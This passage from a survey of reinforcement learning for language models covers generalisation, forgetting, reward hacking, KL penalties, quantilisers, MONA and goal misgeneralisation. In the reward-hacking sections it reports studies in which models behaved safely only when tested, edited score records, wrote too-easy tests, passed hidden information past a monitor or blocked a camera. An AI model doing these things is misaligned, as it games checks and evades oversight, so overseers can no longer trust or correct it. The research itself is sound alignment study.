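for the model with the lowest log-loss on $n$ examples. Fine complexity counts policies that differ slightly, and coarse complexity only those that differ by large factors. Neither term depends explicitly on the length of the answers. The bound requires one of the candidate models to match the data distribution, as Foster and colleagues' guarantee did. It also describes the best-fitting model, and ordinary gradient descent may not find one with good coverage. In a simplified model of text, coverage after gradient descent can get worse in proportion to length, and limiting the size of each update removes the problem.

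The experiments trained a small network to find paths through graphs. Its KL divergence kept improving during training while its coverage sometimes got worse, and for large $N$ coverage predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did. This fits the earlier finding that long training on log-loss can lower pass@k. Developers cannot compute a real model's coverage profile because they do not know $\pi_D$, so Fan Chen and colleagues suggest choosing among saved checkpoints with a tournament. Developers with a verifier can also measure pass@k directly. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, models with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k after it.

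### Why RL helps if it adds no information

A related puzzle is why RL from human feedback works better than fitting the policy directly to human comparisons. The reward model learns only from a fixed set of these comparisons, so sampling more answers from the policy adds no information about what people prefer, and using a reward model can only lose information. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study this question in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

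*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) is the best-known direct method. In its simplest form, it scores an answer by the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it, and adjusts the policy so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones. In theory, fitting a reward model first and then running RL should produce the same policy. As in the earlier analysis of classifiers, a policy that maximises average reward plus entropy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. If the reward is the log-probability of the answer under some policy $\pi$, then $e^{r}$ is the answer's probability under $\pi$, and RL returns the policy that direct fitting found. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same result if the reward models and policies can express the same scores and both optimisations are exact.

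In practice the two routes differed. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise posts, using the same starting SFT model, comparisons and optimiser (DPO) for both routes. For the online route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online route's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap hardly changed with the amount of human data.

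Nearly tripling the number of posts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that the extra samples make the optimisation easier. Online training also kept its advantage when all the comparisons came from a single policy, so the advantage did not depend on giving the reward model more varied data.

They favour the explanation that checking an answer can be simpler than producing one, a difference they call the *generation-verification gap*. To recognise a good route through a maze, a reward model need only learn to check that the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. If simple rules take fewer examples to learn, the comparisons may be enough to teach the reward model but not the policy. RL then uses computation to find a policy that satisfies the simple rule. This is a narrower search than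 fitting any policy that agrees with the comparisons.

This predicts that RL's advantage disappears when checking is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tried summaries only two words long, where there is little to plan, and online training improved the win rate by about 1% at most. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. Computing the score requires the reference summary, and anyone who has that can copy it out. Online training gave no improvement there.

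Both results support the explanation, but they come from one type of task and fairly small models. The explanation applies most directly to reward models fitted to a fixed dataset. A verifier that runs a program against tests adds new information with each check, which gives RL a further advantage that the puzzle leaves out. Swamy and colleagues' account is compatible with the finding that RL mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, because training must still identify the good answers even if the policy could already write them.

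### Carrying a skill over to new rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested whether models had learned a task or only the form they had practised. In GeneralPoints, the model sees four playing cards and has to combine their values to make 24, using each card once. During training the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In V-IRL, the model follows written directions through real streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". In both tests, the instructions stated the new rules. Each task had a text version and a version with images.

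Chu and colleagues first used SFT to teach an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to answer in the right form. They then continued with either more SFT or RL on the original rules. These are the results on the changed rules:

| Task | Before further training | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
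| V-IRL, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The GeneralPoints figures are shares of problems solved, and the V-IRL figures are shares of individual steps taken correctly. RL also did better when the change was visual, such as red cards instead of black ones.

SFT's losses are more striking than RL's gains. After RL, the model still failed 85% of the card problems under the new rules. In the street-navigation task, SFT cut accuracy from 81% to 1%, probably because the model had become fixed on compass words and no longer followed the instruction to use relative ones. A developer might prevent this by mixing both kinds of direction into the demonstrations. RL also differed from SFT in more than the loss, because the model received a verifier's message after each answer and could try again. Chu and colleagues found that allowing more of these attempts was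 important for generalisation. RL still needed SFT to stabilise the format of the answers.

Later work has tried to narrow the gap by changing the data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the examples used for SFT, and notes that SFT on a stronger model's answers can match or beat RL in small models. This suggests that some of SFT's poor generalisation comes from the choice of demonstrations.

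There is also evidence that gains from RL carry over between subjects. The RL models in Yang's study had trained mainly on mathematics. Among those that disclosed their data and had room to finish their answers, physics made up at most about 1% of the training data, yet reliability on physics rose in every case. Yang did not compare them with SFT on the same mathematics problems, so this shows that RL generalises, but not that it generalises better than SFT. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' circuit task, the merged steps also worked with new variables and in a type of circuit that training had never required.

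### Forgetting and distance from the original model

Fine-tuning a model on one task can damage its performance on others, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much forgetting SFT and RL cause. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They then tested the language model on unrelated skills such as general knowledge, common sense and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

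A model can always forget less by learning less, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and on the old ones. With RL, performance on the old tasks hardly changed as the model improved on the new one, even though the runs had no penalty for moving away from the original model. With SFT, the same improvement came with substantial forgetting, especially in mathematics.

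What predicted forgetting best was how far the model's answers on the *new* task had moved. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one, the measure is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

averaged over prompts from the new task. A developer can therefore compute it without any data from the old tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues examined the relationship most closely in a small network that had learned to recognise both digits and items of clothing. They fine-tuned it to name any even digit when the image showed an even digit, and any odd digit otherwise, then measured its accuracy on clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and RL runs. The size of the changes to the network's weights explained between 34% and 58%, depending on how they measured it. For language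 models, the KL curve explained 71%.

In the digit task, many sets of answers are fully correct, but some are much closer to the original model than others. Suppose that for an image of a 4 the original network gives "4" a probability of 60%, the other even digits 20% in total (including 5% for "0"), and the odd digits 20%. It could become fully correct by dropping the odd digits and scaling up the even ones, so that "4" has 75% and the other even digits 25%. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old would then be $-\ln 0.8$, or about 0.22. If the network instead learned from demonstrations that label every even image "0", it would also be fully correct, but the divergence would be $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0.

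Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to whichever fully correct policy has the smallest divergence of this kind. The divergence in the theorem compares the two policies in the opposite order from the one in the forgetting law. In the digit experiment, the two orders predicted forgetting almost equally well, with fits of 0.93 and 0.96.

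If forgetting depends on distance from the original model, SFT should also cause little forgetting when its demonstrations stay close to that model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the digit task by calculating the fully correct labels with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model gave the same trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting as RL did. Forgetting therefore depended more on the distribution the model learned than on the training algorithm.

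Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether RL protected old abilities by penalising wrong answers. A version of REINFORCE that learned only from the model's correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method that used negative examples behaved like SFT. The protection therefore came from training on the model's own current answers. They acknowledge that they cannot explain how a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities, and that they did not test the largest models.

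In *Retaining by Doing*, Howard Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then measured how much performance dropped on other tasks, including refusing harmful requests. Models trained with RL forgot less than models trained with SFT on a larger model's answers. Removing RL's penalty for diverging from the original model made little difference in most cases. Lowering the learning rate in SFT reduced forgetting, but the models did not learn the new task as well, even with more training.

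In their experiments, SFT still forgot more than RL when its examples were the original model's own correct answers. By Shenfeld and colleagues' reasoning, those answers follow the fully correct distribution closest to the original model, so a model that matched this distribution exactly should forget very little. A likely reason is that the network fits a limited set of recorded answers and moves towards their particular wording as training continues. Howard Chen and colleagues found that generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data was enough to reduce forgetting substantially. This takes less computation than generating them at every step, as RL usually does.

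They also simulated forgetting with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. A common rule of thumb suggests that SFT should preserve old knowledge better than RL, because it minimises the KL divergence in the direction that penalises a model for missing any part of the target. SFT did preserve slightly more when the model was a single curve that had to move or stretch. The model lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge under SFT's objective and 0.70 under RL's. When the model had a separate curve for each, SFT's objective drew probability away from the old curve, and the model lost 0.12 of the overlap. RL's objective moved the new curve and left the old one almost untouched. A large language model presumably resembles the second case more closely, but the simulation does not establish that.

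*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how fitting a teacher's wording could make a model give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Suppose a model chooses the highest-scoring phrase from "Yes", "Yeah", "No" and "Nope". On an old question whose right answer is negative, the positive phrases each score 0.9 and the negative ones 1.0. The teacher on a new task is always correct, but it always writes "Yes" instead of "Yeah" and uses the two negative phrases equally often. If fitting this habit raises "Yes" by 0.3 and lowers "Yeah" by 0.3 on the old question too, the average score for a positive answer does not change. But "Yes" now scores 1.2, so the model wrongly chooses it.

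Rewarding correctness gives "Yes" and "Yeah" the same reward. In Liang and colleagues' simplified classifier, RL with exact gradients keeps the two phrases' scores equal if they start equal, and a model that answered the old task perfectly still does so after training. SFT introduces errors on the old task, at least for part of training, if the teacher's preference is stronger for one answer than for the other and the new questions are not centred on zero in the model's representation. The theory covers a linear model with fixed representations. When RL samples its answers, chance can also make it favour one phrase, so the exact result no longer holds.

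RL's tendency to stay close to the original model helps it preserve old abilities, but probably also explains why distillation from a stronger model can extend what a small model can solve when ordinary RL does not. In Howard Chen and colleagues' experiments, SFT on a larger model's answers sometimes improved instruction following more than RL did, but also damaged other abilities more. On-policy distillation may offer a compromise, since the student trains on its own text with guidance from a teacher.

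## When the reward is itself a proxy: reward hacking and its limits

An imitator rarely takes an action that none of its demonstrators would have taken. RL closes the gap between training loss and reward, but it isn't tied to what demonstrators would do. It searches for whatever scores well, and a more thorough search is more likely to end in reward hacking.

Google researchers saw a mild version of this problem in 2016, when they used RL to tune a neural translation system on an automatic score. The score measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. It rose after tuning, but human judges did not rate the translations any higher.

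This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Google's extra optimisation achieved nothing, but in other cases optimising a proxy makes the results worse, often after improving them at first.

### Why true value can rise and then fall

Suppose a cleaning robot divides its time between visible dirt, hidden dirt and standing idle. To its owner, an hour spent on visible dirt is worth 1 and an hour on hidden dirt is worth 1.5. The camera that assigns the reward sees only visible dirt, so the proxy reward is the share of time spent on that. Training changes the shares in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest:

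| Stage | Visible dirt | Hidden dirt | Idle | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Idle time runs out | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At first the extra time comes equally from idling and from hidden dirt. Each hour taken from idling gains the owner 1 and each hour taken from hidden dirt loses 0.5, so the owner gains overall. Once no idle time is left, all the extra time comes from hidden dirt, and every further change is a loss.

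Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same thing can happen in any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, written $\eta(s,a)$. Expected return is then a simple weighted sum:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\eta(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

The possible values of $\eta$ form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. If the true and proxy rewards point less than 90° apart, moving in the proxy's direction raises both while training stays inside the solid. When training reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Training usually reaches several faces, and the risk of lowering the true reward grows as it continues.

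Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small grids, trees and random environments, with proxies that mixed the true reward with an unrelated one. True reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. They generated the rewards at random, so this figure is weak evidence of how often rewards written by people fail.

The geometry also suggests a rule for when to stop training. If the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$, training should end once the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum. For the robot, the angle is about 79°, and its sine is 0.98. This ratio of gain to distance stays at its maximum until the idle time runs out and then drops to 87% of it, so the rule stops training at the best row of the table. In the experiments, the rule always prevented a fall in true reward, but on average it lost between 10%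 and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss occurs because the rule has to stop training as soon as *any* true reward within the permitted angle would start to fall, even if the actual one would keep rising.

Readers of a blog post about the paper, also called *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, doubted that the paper captures the main problem. One pointed out that if a proxy is within $\epsilon$ of the true utility everywhere, optimising it loses at most $2\epsilon$ of true utility. On this view, the serious failures come from proxies that match the goal in familiar situations and break down completely in new ones. The paper's angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, including those nobody has observed, so the angle between such a proxy and the true reward would be large. But a designer who has seen only familiar behaviour would have trouble estimating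 it. Another reader thought RL on language models probably follows a very different path from the theory's.

### When an incomplete reward must do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a proxy reward that includes only some of the features of the world that people care about. In their model, more of each feature is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. They prove that if optimisation converges, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could give up a little more of it in exchange for more of a feature the proxy includes.

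Their example is a recommendation system with four goals: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best choice is 5 for each, a total of 20. A system that maximises only advertising revenue and engagement quality raises each to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1.

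Losing the omitted features is not always bad overall, because the gains elsewhere may be worth more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for a condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually makes things arbitrarily bad. They require that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility is *compact*, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, trading one feature for another indefinitely must eventually lower utility.

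In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough. In one of Neth's examples, the condition holds, but the omitted feature soon reaches its minimum, and utility ends at 4.25, above its starting value of 4. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, and proxies can clearly do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

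Neth instead compares the outcome with the present. Optimising the proxy will eventually make things worse than they are now if some feature it omits is currently above its minimum and every feasible state that minimises that feature is worse than the current state. The cleaning robot meets this condition, because without any work on hidden dirt its value is at most 1.0, compared with 1.1 at the start. It does not meet the compactness condition, since its owner would always gain by trading visible cleaning for hidden cleaning. Neth's result still concerns only the long run and does not show how soon the harm begins.

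### Measuring overoptimisation in language models

Collecting enough human judgements to measure the whole curve is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimised against a proxy, using either PPO or *best-of-n* sampling, and checked the results with the gold model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one.

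If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence of the optimised policy from the original, the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and on the proxy model. The best-of-n score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, for instance, it reaches its maximum of 1 at a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers, and is back to zero at 16 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened with 60,000.

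They attribute the two terms mainly to different kinds of error. Random errors in the proxy make some answers look better than they are. If these errors vary as much as the true scores do, only half of each gain in the proxy score is real. Such errors reduce $\alpha$, but they cannot make the true score fall as long as they are normally distributed or small. The fall probably comes from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

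Larger proxy models and more comparisons both reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Retraining the proxy on fresh feedback during RL should also help. If the policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with retraining before each, the RL formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d\ln k$, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same.

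Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula also fits DPO and similar methods.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the true scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain over the original policy is at most

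$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve is typically only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average. If $p$ is 1, then 10,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 9.9 nats and a gain of at most $4.45\sigma$. Ten times as many comparisons raise these figures only to 12.2 nats and $4.94\sigma$.

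In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, curves of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation. The formula indicates when further optimisation stops helping, but its curve levels off instead of falling, so it does not predict how much damage over-optimisation does.

Both sets of experiments treat the gold model's score as the truth. They leave out any difference between what human labellers choose and what people want, so the real gap is probably larger.

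### Rewarding the means instead of the end

Human feedback can also contain a systematic error that more data would not remove. People often judge an action by where it leads, but the usual way of fitting a reward model assumes that they judge only what has already happened. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that the fitted reward can then reflect a state's *value*, which includes the rewards expected later, instead of only its *reward*.

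The example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives a reward of 0 and can try to move on, but rarely succeeds. If it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state, where it receives a reward of -1 per step and can stay or continue to the goal. The goal gives a large reward and sends the agent back to the common state.

Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 20, and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1% of the time. An agent that always moves on averages a true reward of 0.19 per step. Suppose the proxy gives the intermediate state +1 because reaching it is a sign of progress. Staying there forever then gives a proxy reward of 1 per step, while always moving on gives 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. A proxy that is 93% true reward and 7% value is enough to cause this.

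Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and judge them by the value of the resulting state, the usual method recovers the value function itself. They point to a 2018 study of Atari games with learned rewards. In one game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key but stayed on the top rung indefinitely. It is hard to say how common this failure is, because the theorem covers only the three-state example and the learned reward in a real game is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

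Rewarding each action by its advantage would avoid the error in principle, because the agent gains nothing by staying in a promising state. But Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and others in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

### Loopholes that language models find

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes four training environments with deliberate loopholes. Models could gain reward by behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests, copying text to raise an automatic score, overstating their confidence in their answers, or changing an exposed record of their score. They often learned to use these loopholes without being told to.

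Ordinary performance measures did not always reveal the problem, because in some cases the models' normal scores stayed the same or improved as the exploitation became more common. SFT on answers from a teacher that had already learned the loophole could pass the behaviour on to other models. In several cases, however, the behaviour was harder to remove from models that had learned it through RL. The experiments show that models can find such loopholes, but not how often real training environments contain them, because the researchers put the loopholes there.

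A developer can usually repair a loophole after finding it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that such repairs will not be enough for very capable agents, because there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. Under an outcome objective, an incompetent agent is fairly safe because it cannot achieve much, including harm, but a highly competent agent can reach extreme outcomes that the proxy scores wrongly.

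They measure how much information the proxy must contain about the designer's real preferences. In a simplified version, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of the others. If a share $v$ of outcomes is safe and the designer wants the agent to reach a safe one with probability $V$, the number of bits is at least

$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{v}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-v}\right]$$

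where $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to identify enough safe ones to cover the possibilities. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the designer wants only a 50% chance of safety, the expression in brackets is about 4 bits. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits, and a human comparison supplies at most one.

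The weak point is the assumption that knowing about one outcome reveals nothing about others. Marklund and colleagues also analyse groups of outcomes with the same reward, but keep the amount of information required large by assuming that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If most groups contained an outcome the agent could attain, far fewer bits would be enough. They also prove that even a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent optimises it only gently. The most common safeguard in language-model training is also based on limiting optimisation.

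### Penalising distance from an imitator

The safeguard is to subtract a KL penalty from the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is usually the model after SFT, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the new policy closer to it. The penalty discourages the policy from often doing what $\pi_0$ almost never does. But it limits an average, so it can still permit a large change in how often the policy takes one rare action. If $\pi_0$ takes some harmful action once in a million attempts, a policy limited to a total KL divergence of 5 nats from $\pi_0$ could take it 41% of the time and otherwise behave as before. With a limit of 1 nat, the policy could still take that action nearly 10% of the time.

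The evidence that the penalty improves results is also mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping RL early. It kept the policy closer to the original but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from it. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Another option is to correct the reward model so it doesn't overrate unfamiliar answers. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that optimising an ordinary reward model without a KL penalty led to reward hacking, but that a policy trained with a pessimistic reward model did better without the penalty than with it.

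Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The penalty keeps the agent close to a model of human behaviour, not to the humans. This imitator may give a small probability to an action that people would never take, because it cannot rule the action out. A policy that sometimes takes that action can then be very close to the imitator even though its KL divergence from the humans is infinite.

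The problem should be worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computer program as an explanation of the human behaviour it has seen, giving shorter programs more weight. One program behaves like the humans until some unprecedented event and then maximises reward. Past data cannot lower its weight relative to the human-like program, since both have made the same predictions so far. If it is 100 bits longer, the imitator gives it at least $2^{-100}$ times as much weight. After the event, an agent can follow the reward-maximising program with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 100 bits, or 69 nats. Over 100,000 tokens, that is less than 0.001 nats per token.

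More demonstrations barely help, because simple events keep happening for the first time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly.

Real language models are not ideal imitators of this kind, and RL would still have to find the policy the theorem describes. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned an agent with a penalty for diverging from the language model Mixtral, and the agent did exploit the fact that the base model rarely rules out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose instead an imitator that asks a person for help when uncertain. This avoids the problem in theory, but the ideal version cannot be computed, and they had no way to test it.

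### Quantilisers

A *quantiliser*, which Taylor proposed in the mid-2010s, limits how much more likely any single action can become. It ranks the actions that a base policy might take by their proxy reward, then samples from the top share $q$ in proportion to their original probabilities. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[\text{harm}]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\text{harm}]$$

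for any harm that is never negative, whatever the proxy rewards. A quantiliser with $q=1/148$ is about 5 nats from its base policy. It can raise a one-in-a-million action to at most 148 in a million, or 0.015%, whereas a KL budget of the same size allows 41%.

The protection is weaker against common faults. If one answer in ten from the base policy is misleading, a quantiliser with $q=1/10$ could choose a misleading one every time. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar guarantee, because it makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as it is under the base policy, but Gao and colleagues still found that its true score eventually fell.

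Quantilisers also struggle with long tasks. If an agent applies a quantiliser with $q=1/2$ separately to each of 20 decisions, a particular sequence can become $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely as under the base policy. Ranking complete trajectories avoids this, but the agent then needs enough samples to find good ones. A quantiliser also cannot do much better than the base policy at its best, so it gives up much of what makes RL useful. Cohen and colleagues' objection applies here too, since the guarantee depends on the base policy giving low probability to the actions that should be rare.

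### Feedback on steps, and short-sighted optimisation

Graders can also score each step instead of the final result. This makes credit assignment easier and lets graders reward an approach they understand, even if a strange one would score better on the final result. But it does not remove the incentive to plan a hack. RL usually adds up rewards across steps, so an agent can still take an early action because it makes a later reward easier to obtain.

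Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this incentive by making the optimisation short-sighted. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training maximises only

$$r_{\text{immediate}}(s,a)+r_{\text{approval}}(s,a)$$

and ignores the rewards for later steps. The approval term is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in future. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it gains nothing from influencing its later states or rewards.

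The experiments compared MONA with ordinary RL on two tasks for the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, using the same rewards for both methods. In the first task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. The model trained with ordinary RL learned to write tests that were too easy, so its programs scored well on its own tests and badly on a separate, thorough set. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

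The second task was to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary RL did better than is possible without using nationality, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. It had learned to pass nationality through the summary in a way the monitor almost never penalised. MONA scored about as well as an agent could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference.

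In one version of the loan task, the approval was a score of how well a fixed copy of the decision-maker did when it acted on the summary. The agent soon learned to influence that copy, and the hacking returned. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not how the plan turned out. This rules out estimating a step's value by sampling continuations from that step.

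Short-sighted optimisation also makes it harmless to confuse reward with value in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example. The goal has a higher value than the intermediate state, so an agent that looks only one step ahead moves on to the goal instead of staying to collect the same reward repeatedly. Karwowski and colleagues likewise found less severe falls in true reward for short-sighted agents.

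The experiments with language models had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues tested longer tasks in a simple grid where an agent could block a camera to earn extra reward. Agents that looked further ahead were more likely to block the camera, but when the approval was noisy, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task at all. Noisy approval therefore narrows the range of planning horizons at which an agent can complete the task without cheating.

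MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as a program written to recognise the test cases, or an answer that flatters the overseer. A developer can enlarge the steps to cover more of a task, but the overseer then has to judge larger pieces of work. MONA also limits a system's ability. AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol, initially looked like a blunder to top players, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues accepted this loss of ability only for future systems whose plans people could not check, and in January 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the models of the time.

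## What agents trained on outcomes come to pursue

Reward hacking exploits a flaw in the reward. But an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward with no flaw, because training scores only behaviour. Two policies that behave identically in every training situation earn the same reward, even if they would behave differently elsewhere.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used RL to train agents with a reward for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still cleared the obstacles skilfully but often ran past it to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities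 in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

The failure resembles causal confusion in imitation learning, where a policy relies on the wrong input. An imitator can often correct that mistake by acting for itself and seeing the results. The CoinRun agents acted for themselves, but this didn't help because running right and seeking the coin had the same result in every training level.

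Langosco and colleagues found a similar failure in a game where agents needed keys to open chests and earned rewards only for the chests. The agents trained in levels where keys were scarce. In levels with plenty of keys, they kept collecting keys they didn't need. Marklund and colleagues' agent also pursued a means as an end, but it did so because it was rewarded for the means as if it were the end.

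Moving the coin in a small fraction of the training levels made the CoinRun failure much rarer. To do this, though, the designer has to notice that two goals coincide. Researchers have since trained agents with over 100 training pipelines and tested each pipeline in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They used the results to fit a model, latent policy gradients, that uses an agent's training to predict how it will behave in new environments.

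Moving the coin also cannot reveal every wrong goal:

| What the agent pursues | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin elsewhere | Agent learns that the grader now rewards avoiding the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Earns the reward | Takes the coin | Takes the coin |
| The end of the level | Earns the reward | Runs past the coin | Runs to the end |
| Whatever it expects the grader to reward | Earns the reward | Takes the coin | Avoids the coin |

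A small game-playing network is unlikely to behave like the agent in the last row, since it has no information about graders. A language model could, because its training data includes a great deal of text about how developers train models.

### Reward as a selection pressure

Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) argues that RL agents need not end up pursuing reward. In a policy gradient method, the reward only multiplies the update, which strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded actions. That computation need not refer to reward. Betley's *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026) quotes an example that originated with Turner, in which an agent learns a rule for grabbing any rubbish near the centre of its view. Such a rule can earn high reward in training without representing reward.

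Turner's argument shows that reward-seeking does not follow from the definition of RL, but it leaves open whether RL produces reward-seeking in practice. In 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris published the *behavioural selection model*, an account of which *cognitive patterns* training is likely to select. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the AI that influences its actions, such as the rubbish-grabbing rule. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. If several patterns do this equally well, the result depends on how likely each one was to begin with. In CoinRun, for instance, running right may have been easier to learn than recognising a coin.

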